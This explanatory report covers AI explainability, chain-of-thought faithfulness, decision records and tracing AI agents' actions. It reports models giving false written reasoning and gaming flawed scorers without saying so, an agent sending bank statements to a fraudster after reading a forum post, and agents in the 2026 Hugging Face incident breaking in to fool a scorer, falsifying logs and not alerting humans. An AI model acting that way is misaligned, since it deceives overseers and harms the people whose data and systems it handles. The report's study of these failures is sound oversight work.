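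Nanda, whose team had been doubtful a year earlier, wrote one of the outside reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. He found the evidence for some kind of internal working memory compelling and replicated the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. But on some of the prompts he looked at, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so those prompts are weaker evidence that the model was reasoning in stages. Nanda expects the lens to help auditors form hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithm. For example, the lens may show that "spider" was involved without showing how the model got from webs to spiders.

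The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Anthropic also does not know what determines which concepts enter the J-space.

### Is the written reasoning faithful?

The chain of thought is much easier to read than a graph. It is also part of the model's computation, since each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. But it may still be incomplete or false.

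Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. In the third case, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed Haiku dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.755, taking the angle in radians.) Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer, although its written steps started with the cosine and multiplied it by 5.

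To find out how often this happens, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger experiment, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. There were six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that it had used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using it.

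Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Training the model to get more answers right raised its faithfulness at first, but this levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

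If a bank employee added "looks like a refusal to me" to an applicant's file, a model might follow the remark but write three paragraphs explaining the refusal by missed payments. The lender could check for this by deleting the remark and running the model again several times to see whether the decision changes, but not by reading the explanation more carefully.

Other measurements give very different rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both, and argues for each, is probably producing reasons to fit an answer it was already biased towards. They found this pattern in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7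 Sonnet is also the model that left out the hint three times in four. The two experiments measure different failures, so neither rate measures the model's overall faithfulness.

The difficulty of the task also matters. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, repeated the experiment with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to reason in writing to use a hint, its text nearly always showed that it had used the hint.

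A chain of thought can be unfaithful in places and still reveal that a model is cheating, so many safety researchers now ask whether it is monitorable, meaning whether a reader can learn what they need to know about the model's behaviour from it. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models used as monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. They also found that longer reasoning usually made a model easier to monitor.

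These results may not hold for newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, is less monitorable. Anyone relying on the chain of thought as evidence of how a model decides would need to measure its monitorability again for each new model. Whether the chain of thought is useful as a record of what an agent did is a separate question.

### Can an explanation be both accurate and comprehensible?

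Better tools might close many of these gaps, but Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some will always remain. He claims that no explanation of certain decisions by an advanced AI can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems that act in new and unrestricted domains, and accepts that people can understand simple systems.

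His example is a mortgage model that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing every fact and its weight would be accurate but useless. Naming only the top two would help, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

Yampolskiy supports this with an argument about data compression. An explanation must be shorter than the model, or it is just a copy, and it must keep everything relevant to the decision. But no method can shorten every string of data without losing information. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so at least one of the eight can't have a shorter code of its own. He concludes that some decisions have no shorter explanation that is fully accurate. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but he thinks it would then make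 worse decisions.

The mathematics correctly shows that some strings can't be compressed, but his argument also requires that actual decisions be like them, which it doesn't show. Such strings look random, while a trained model works only because its data contain patterns. More importantly, an explanation of one decision doesn't have to let the reader reconstruct the whole model. Suppose the invented lender's model had 98 other inputs, which together could raise a score by at most 0.05. An applicant with both marks would score at most 0.35, so "anyone with both marks falls below 0.40" would be a short and perfectly accurate explanation of her refusal. If the other inputs could raise her score by 0.15, that explanation would fail, because some people with both marks would get loans. Whether a short and accurate explanation exists depends on the model and the case.

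Yampolskiy also argues that people may not be clever enough to understand some explanations, much as a small child can't follow an account of DNA. This is plausible for explanations from a mind far beyond ours, although people can understand long proofs in parts or have a computer check them. His example of an ideal explanation is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. That would prove the move was good, but not show how the program found it. In practice, a player would usually want the proof, which suggests that explanations often shouldn't be judged by how complete they are.

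Yampolskiy himself accepts that an explanation's usefulness depends on its reader, and a partial account may be enough for that reader's purpose. A doctor who wants to know which diagnosis led Haiku to ask about visual disturbances can find out from a partial graph and one experiment, without learning how the model handles grammar.

Showing that something played no part in a decision is much harder than showing that it did. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model used an applicant's sex. If suppressing features related to sex changes the recommendation, that is good evidence that it did. If nothing changes, sex may still have had an influence through attention, the corrections, or a feature the auditor has labelled as something else. Ruling this out from the model's internals would require a nearly complete account of them, which no current method can provide for a large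 language model. A better test would be to change the applicant's sex in many files, along with names and any other details that reveal it, and compare the recommendations.

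## What must be recorded to trace a decision?

An auditor can change an applicant's sex in old files and compare the recommendations only if the lender has kept the files and the model. If the lender has overwritten either, no method of explanation will let the auditor rerun the old decisions. So the lender has to decide in advance what to record, based on what people may later ask.

### From the model to the organisation

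Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) requires records of how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, so that a reader can work out why it behaves as it does. A log of inputs and outputs would meet only a small part of this requirement. Kroll took the requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the tools available to developers, and found gaps.

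*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A court reviewing such a decision usually asks whether the official followed a proper process rather than whether the outcome was right. For example, it may check whether the official considered all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones. The paper calls an automated process reviewable if its records allow the same kind of check. A reviewer could examine which factors the designers selected, what data they used for training and what inputs the model received, without understanding the model's weights.

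Cobbe and colleagues' framework covers commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For the lender, the commissioning records would include the minutes of the meeting that approved automated scoring, any assessment of its likely effects and the contract with the vendor. They want these records because problems often start outside the model, for instance when an organisation uses it for the wrong purpose. They also add "unwitting opacity" to Burrell's three kinds, which occurs when nobody thought to record the information. This is probably the easiest kind of opacity to prevent, but it may be impossible to fix once the people who remember have left.

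They recommend recording only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will need it. But incomplete records can mislead. If the lender keeps detailed logs of its model but no record of how it chose the threshold, an investigator may blame the model simply because that is where the evidence is.

### The lender's decision record

Suppose the applicant applied on 3 March and the lender kept this record.

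| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input and source | Missed payment: yes (credit bureau file, fetched 3 March, 10:14) |
| Input and source | Moved to current address: 1 July (application form) |
| Computed feature | Eight months at address, so "short" (under 12 months; feature code version 3) |
| Model and training data | Version 7, trained on the January extract of past loans |
| Score | 0.30 |
| Threshold | 0.40, in force since 10 January |
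| Rule applied | Refuse any score below the threshold |
| Human review | Employee 12 confirmed the refusal after six seconds |
| Notice | Letter sent 4 March, giving both marks as reasons |

The sources matter because the applicant may dispute the missed payment, and the lender then needs to know whom to ask.

Computed features are easy to forget to record. Other software turns the date 1 July into a number of months, and then into a yes or no, which the model receives instead of the date. If the developers later reduce the cut-off for a short stay from 12 months to six, the same date no longer counts as one. Rerunning the application with the new code would then produce a score of 0.50 and an approved loan, even though the model hadn't changed.

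A decision record needs separate fields for the score, threshold and rule because different people may control them. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), Oleg Solozobov gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 for fraud risk. It goes through because staff review only payments that score 0.75 or more, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it badly, or the threshold may have been wrong for that type of payment. An investigator needs both numbers to consider both possibilities, but they may be in separate logs because data scientists often own the model while a business team owns the rules.

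The entry for human review shows that an employee confirmed the refusal, but not whether he thought about it, although the six seconds he took strongly suggest that he didn't. A copy of the letter lets an auditor compare its stated reasons with the rest of the record, which would have been useful in the case of Earnest's drop-down menu.

### Replaying, judging and explaining

The lender can use this record to replay the decision if it has kept model version 7 and feature code version 3 themselves, not just their names. It runs the same inputs through both and gets 0.30 again. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 9* similarly calls for American criminal courts to have an unalterable audit trail of the information behind each defendant's risk score. The defence should have access to the trail, and auditors should be able to use it to reproduce the calculation.

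But a successful replay doesn't show that the process was appropriate. Solozobov points out that many logs contain enough to repeat a decision but too little to judge whether the system had the right data or the model was fit for its purpose. He describes a payment that nobody reviews because it scores 0.62 for fraud risk on out-of-date data, when current data would give 0.85. The log is complete and accurately records what the system received, so a replay would reproduce the mistake. Similarly, the lender's record shows that the credit bureau reported a missed payment, but not whether the applicant actually missed one.

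To judge the process, a reviewer would also need to know who approved version 7, how well it had predicted repayment by people with both marks, and why the lender chose 0.40. These are the organisational records that Cobbe and colleagues want. Even with all of them, somebody still has to make the judgement. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a technical definition under which each element of a software product should establish "its reason for existing", but points out that the records cannot show whether the reason is good enough. If the minutes record that the directors chose 0.40 to limit losses, a regulator could accept that this was their reason and still object.

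The record doesn't explain the score either, though replaying the decision can help. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) proposed building systems that can repeat past decisions with altered inputs to find out which inputs were responsible. The lender could use its record to work out a counterfactual for the applicant, but no field in it records why the model penalises the two marks more heavily together.

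Conversely, a lender might keep the minutes, test results and approvals while its vendor deletes the old model. A court could then find the process sound but be unable to confirm that this applicant's score should have been 0.30.

### Two proposed formats

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard record for a single decision. Its fields fall into six groups: context and inputs, logic, connections to other systems, quality indicators, human overrides, and time. The most unusual group, connections to other systems, records which earlier decisions fed into this one and how the system combined them. This would matter if a separate fraud check had already flagged an applicant.

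The schema has three levels of detail, so that a busy system can keep short records of minor decisions. Only ten fields are compulsory at every level. They include an identifier, the output, the time and whether a person overrode the system, but not the inputs, the score or the model. A lender could therefore comply at the lowest level and still be unable to replay its decisions. Solozobov intends full records for high-stakes decisions, and a loan refusal should surely count as one.

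He compared the schema with more than 25 existing formats and found that no other covered all four layers he had identified, namely models, rules, links between systems and governance. This is weak evidence that the schema is the best, because he designed it to cover those layers. He also used published benchmarks of five logging systems to estimate whether they could handle records of this size. Neither exercise tests whether an investigator could use the records to reconstruct a real decision.

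Solozobov's two papers treat the "decision logic" field differently. *Decision Trace Schema* warns that logging alone can't fill it for a neural network, because the network contains no list of rules or alternatives it considered. *Governed Auditable Decisioning* counts the field as filled for an ordinary scoring model, because the stored weights can reproduce its output. Since weights are enough to replay a decision but not to explain it, the field's definition needs to state whether it is for replay or explanation.

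Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording every stage of a language model's life, from its training data to its daily use. Their audit trail records technical events, such as a training run or a change to the standard instructions in every prompt. It also records approvals, waivers that allow someone to skip a normal control, and formal statements about matters such as data licences. The entry for each of these human decisions includes a name, a reason and a scope.

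Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was running, with what instructions and settings, and who had approved them. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files and emails. With an audit trail, the bank could look it up by date. They accept that the trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If someone changed the instructions on Monday and the bad advice began on Tuesday, the bank would still have to test whether the change was responsible.

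They built a small open-source program to show that such a trail is feasible, and it connects to common tools for training and running models. They did not measure how much it slows a system down or whether it helps investigators. By default, its log of the model's use keeps mainly fingerprints of the requests and responses. The bank could use these to check that a customer's copy of a conversation is genuine, but not to recover a conversation if no copy survived.

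### Why identical prompts can give different answers

A lender can easily reproduce a decision made by a scoring formula, but a language model may give a different answer when it is run again, even if the lender has kept the prompt, the weights and every setting.

A model's text can vary between runs, usually in part because of random sampling, which developers can turn off so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The text can still vary after that, because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

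Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem further in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes from moment to moment. The software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes, so one user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. The team found that the usual software gives the same result every time for exactly the same batch, which ruled out a common theory that the main cause was the unpredictable order in which a chip's many processors finish their work.

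These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and that choice affects the text that follows. The team asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the same request each time and with random sampling off. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

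Their fix makes the software add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement.

A lender that uses a language model should therefore save the answer and not rely on regenerating it. For an exact replay, it would also need the same inference software and type of chip, the fixed order of addition and, if sampling was on, the random seed. When a vendor runs the model, the lender can't control most of these. It can send the prompt another 100 times and find, say, that the model recommends refusal 97 times. This would show how the model usually responds, but not what it did on 3 March.

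### What a hash chain can prove

A saved record is weak evidence if the lender could have changed it after the complaint arrived. Many designs, including both proposed formats, protect the log with a hash chain. A hash is a short number that a program computes from data, and changing the data will almost certainly change the hash. The program computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.

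For example, a toy rule multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 12. The lender records the applicant's score of 30, a letter giving reason 12 ("low income"), and a complaint that arrives 21 days later. It then secretly changes the reason to 17 ("missed payment").

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
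|---|---|---|
| Score: 30 | 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, so 14 | 14 |
| Reason: 12, changed to 17 | 7 × 14 + 12 = 110, so 10 | 7 × 14 + 17 = 115, so 15 |
| Complaint: day 21 | 7 × 10 + 21 = 91, so 91 | 7 × 15 + 21 = 126, so 26 |

If the lender changes only the reason, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 15 where the log has 10. This simplified rule is easy to cheat, since reason 112 gives the same hash as reason 12. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash.

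The lender could instead recalculate every hash after the change, and the new chain would be consistent. It could also delete the complaint and leave a valid chain of two entries. An auditor can detect either alteration only if someone outside the lender's control has kept the original final hash, 91. Ojewale and colleagues suggest registering hashes with an external service. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a program that gives whoever requested a decision a signed receipt, which they can later use to demand the matching record.

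No chain can show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the bureau's file wrongly records a missed payment, the chain preserves that error. It also preserves a false reason that an employee enters on the day of the refusal. Beshane acknowledges that his own program can't verify the model's name, the user's identity or the time if another program supplies them. It also can't prove that the model ran at all or reveal an event that nobody logged. An auditor has to check these things against outside evidence, such as payment records from the applicant's bank.

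### Tracing an output to training data

The decision record names the extract of past loans that the developers used to train version 7. Someone might also ask which of those loans led to the refusal.

For language models, the simplest method is to search the training data for matching text. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It finds long, unusual passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them within seconds, even though the data contain trillions of tokens.

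A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document, but Liu and colleagues caution that it doesn't show the document influenced the answer. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and writes that a missed payment is a strong sign of future default, and the tool finds the same sentence in a banking textbook. Thousands of other documents probably make the same point in other words, so the model might have written the sentence without the textbook. Documents that share no phrase with the recommendation may have influenced it more.

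The influence of a document or record is how much the result would have changed without it. Suppose version 7 gives people with both marks a score of 0.30 because its training data contained ten such borrowers, of whom three repaid. Without one of the seven who defaulted, the score would have been 3/9, or 0.33. Without three of them, it would have been 3/7, or 0.43, and the applicant would have got her loan. If those three defaults were clerical errors, they caused her refusal, even though her own file contained no errors.

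Retraining a large model without each record in turn would be far too expensive. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect from the trained model instead:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training records and ∇L(z) is how steeply the error on record z changes with the weights. H measures how sharply the average error curves as the weights change. The sharper the curve, the less the weights shift when a record is removed. In the example, the only weight is the score of 0.30. If L is half the squared error, H is 1 and the slope for a borrower who defaulted is 0.30. The estimated effect of removing him is 0.30/10, or 0.03, close to the true change of 0.033.

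The estimate gets worse as the changes get larger. By this method, removing three defaults would add 0.09, giving a score of 0.39 and another refusal, whereas retraining gives 0.43 and a loan. The method is also less reliable for neural networks, because training rarely finds the exact minimum that the formula assumes. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions are often a poor match for the results of retraining a network, and that they approximate the answer to a somewhat different question.

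Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic nevertheless applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023. In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared the output's theme but not its wording, so a search for matching text would miss them. The method is useful for studying what models learn in general, but it gives much weaker evidence that a particular document caused a particular refusal, because retraining a model of that size to check is too expensive.

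### What records cost

A scoring model needs little storage. At five kilobytes per record, a million decisions take up five gigabytes. Language models need more, because every old version must remain available for replay. At two bytes per weight, each version of the Qwen model that wrote about Feynman takes up 470 gigabytes. Long-running systems can also produce millions of log entries, so investigators need software to search them.

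Secure logging also takes time. A record that exists only in a computer's memory disappears if the computer crashes, so a careful system waits until the record is written to disk before it returns a decision. On the one computer that Beshane tested, waiting cut the program's capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to 240 and raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The slowdown wouldn't affect the lender, since 240 requests a second is about 20 million applications a day, but it might affect a company that screens card payments for a whole country.

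Privacy is harder to reconcile with replay. Solozobov recommends storing hashes of personal data in place of the data. But the lender can't run its model on a hash, so it must keep the real values somewhere to repeat the decision. A plain hash also may not hide much. The missed-payment field has only two possible values, so anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which matches, unless the lender adds a secret random number before hashing. If the applicant has a right to have her data erased, the lender can keep the real values encrypted outside the chain and destroy the key when she asks. The chain stays intact, but nobody can replay her decision.

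Records also expose staff to monitoring. The entry showing that Employee 12 took six seconds could help the applicant prove that nobody reviewed her case, but his manager could also use it to time his work. Ojewale and colleagues want to limit access to logs and record each access.

Companies may be unwilling to share records that reveal their models or data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a vendor publish a signed reference to each record, with a hash of the model and its version number, and keep the record's contents private. An auditor with permission to see the model could later confirm that it was the one the vendor had named. The applicant couldn't learn anything from the hash, but full disclosure might not help her much either. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation can also hide the relevant facts by disclosing too much. If the lender answered her complaint with 10,000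 pages of logs, she might never find the line about the missed payment.

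## How are the actions of AI agents traced?

A loan score comes from a single calculation, so one record can hold everything needed to repeat it. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a mistake near the start may not cause harm until many steps later.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, list four features that distinguish agents from a chatbot that only answers: agents call tools that act on other systems, carry out many steps without returning to a person, delegate work to other agents, and read outside material such as emails and web pages. The combined result of these steps can therefore be something nobody authorised, even if somebody authorised each step. Kurtz and Krawiecka also see a possible gap in accountability wherever one agent hands work to another, because organisations rarely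 specify who is responsible for the whole chain.

### One task, from request to harm

Suppose the refused applicant complains that the missed payment isn't hers. A phone company reported it, so an employee asks the lender's agent to dispute it. The lender's agent can't send email itself, so it passes the emailing to an agent run by another firm.

| Step | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
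| 1 | Employee 20 | Asked the lender's agent to dispute the missed payment |
| 2 | Lender's agent | Searched the web for the phone company's disputes address |
| 3 | Lender's agent | Opened a forum post that gave an address and told readers to include three months of bank statements |
| 4 | Lender's agent | Asked the email agent to send the dispute and the statements to that address |
| 5 | Email agent | Sent them |

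The address belongs to a fraudster, who now has the applicant's bank statements.

If only the last entry survives, the email agent appears to be at fault. The fourth entry shows that it did what the lender's agent asked. But the lender and the email firm keep separate records of that request, and an investigator has to match them by time unless both carry the same task number.

The third entry shows where the address came from. The lender needs the text of the post as the agent read it, because the fraudster may have since deleted the post. Without the text, nobody could tell whether the agent had copied the address or made it up. The search results saved in step 2 would show whether they also included the phone company's own page.

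To test whether the post caused the leak, a developer could restart the agent after step 2, give it the phone company's page instead of the post and see what it does. This requires a saved copy of everything the tools returned and a dummy email service, so that the test doesn't send the statements again. The developer would also need to repeat the test several times, because a language model's output can vary between runs.

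### Who should log what

Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an AI agent decided and did, during a task and afterwards. It is one of ten principles in a report on managing the risks of agents. That report is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The companion report assigns most of the work to the agent's developer, who should build software that logs inputs, tool calls and their settings, outputs and outcomes. The log should also cover the agent's reasoning, including how it divided up the goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Users should be able to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer, here the lender, should adapt the logging to its own use, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents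 work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent, even across organisations. In the example, that might be the lender, the email firm or a third company, so they would need to agree in advance who is responsible.

A log cannot quite provide everything called for in the guidance. A developer can record the forum post and the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, but written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced a model. Detailed logs are also a security risk. The companion report cites Google's warning that they may contain sensitive inputs, and a full log of this task would contain another copy of the applicant's bank statements.

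### From an action to a person

Agent identifiers are meant to link an action to the software and people behind it. Suppose the message to the fraudster carries the identifier 88-3, which belongs to one copy of the email agent working on one task. The email firm's register shows which model version and instructions 88-3 used. The agent's credential, a digital pass, identifies Employee 20 as the person it was acting for. The credential covers only this dispute and expires after an hour.

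The companion report recommends giving agents credentials that are limited in scope and time and that they can't transfer. It also describes a growing consensus that agents should act openly on a user's behalf and not as if they were the user. If the email agent had logged in with Employee 20's password, he would appear in the records as the sender of the statements.

The link to a model version breaks if a developer changes the model but keeps the old identifier. The companion report therefore recommends that model developers announce important changes, such as further training, and that deployers renew credentials when the model changes. Some agents exist only briefly, so they need temporary credentials and a register that outlasts them. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a scheme that records every delegation as a separate link that others can verify. Here the links would run from Employee 20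 to the lender's agent and then to the email agent. They would show who authorised whom, but they would not settle who was to blame for the leak, because Employee 20 had asked only for a dispute.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition of the step to look for. A mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

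Here τ is the original run and τ′ is the same run with that one mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause.

In the example, the lender's agent could have opened the phone company's page at step 3 or checked the address at step 4, and the email agent could have checked it at step 5. Any of these would have prevented the leak, so the rule picks step 3. Step 3 is a sensible place to start repairs, but choosing it is only a convention. A court might care more that the email agent would send bank statements to an address nobody had checked.

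Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents that had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the labels treated as correct are partly a matter of judgement.

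The researchers then asked language models to find the same faults, using three methods. In the first, they gave the model the whole log at once. In the second, they showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake. In the third, they asked it which half of the log contained the mistake, then split that half again, until one step was left. With the third method, a model that picked the correct half 70% of the time would find the right step in a 64-step log only about 12% of the time, because it would have to be right six times in a row.

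The best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On the one hand-designed system, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time. These figures are averages over tests in which the model had the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it didn't. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were not good enough for practical use either.

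*TRAIL* (2025) sets a different task, finding and classifying every error in a record. It contains 148 records with 841 labelled errors in more than 20 categories. Some records come from a group of agents doing research and others from a single agent fixing software. The best model in the original tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only about 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) uses the same records to test a newer method, with separate scores for locating errors, classifying them and doing both.

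The models in the 2025 tests are now old. An investigation in the summer of 2026 relied on a much newer model and involved far larger records than either benchmark.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

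The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, they counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. A later check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board, which produced 1,196 transcripts.

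To check how complete the larger set was, the investigators had an AI agent look for the action that produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action for 93 and the probable author of another six. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a little strong, since one miss in 100 is compatible with nearly 5% of the activity being missing. The transcripts also have gaps, so METR estimates that they record a bit over 90% of the activity.

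The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 20 and 10:30 at step 80, they would place step 40 at 10:10. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test drew disproportionately on stretches of the record with many known times, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy.

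It was also hard to tell which agent had written a message, because the agents had chosen their own names and anyone could post under any name. One agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had begun to prove their identity with cryptographic signatures, but they signed only 429 messages. The investigators were not confident that a name usually referred to the same agent until they could trace messages to transcripts.

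### Reading with an unreliable assistant

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search all of them for twelve kinds of behaviour, rate each example from 1 to 5 and write summaries. The three then read selected passages themselves.

Identifying who wrote a known message is much easier than deciding which step caused a failure, and the model was less reliable at harder tasks. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could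 not rule out that its assistant had lied.

### What the agents were trying to do

The investigators had the model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
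| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for another way to get a passing mark from the scorer, the program that would mark their work. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

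The table alone would be weak support, because nobody had time to check the classifications in detail and a chain of thought can omit a model's real reasons. But the message board also supports the conclusion, as METR believes that most of the messages from the evening of 9 July until the attack began were about ways to fool the scorer. The conclusion is therefore fairly convincing for the group, but less so for any one agent, since most of the 100 showed both motives and METR found them hard to separate.

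The evidence is clearer that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The model found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

### What remained uncertain

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful changes would have been harder to notice. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because the entries were already false when they were recorded. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that they changed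 much.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down but doesn't know why. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model. The investigators also could not test their account by rerunning this model under different conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

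OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The commenter thought legislators should consider requiring this access for serious incidents if companies would not grant it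 voluntarily.

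## What must an affected person be told?

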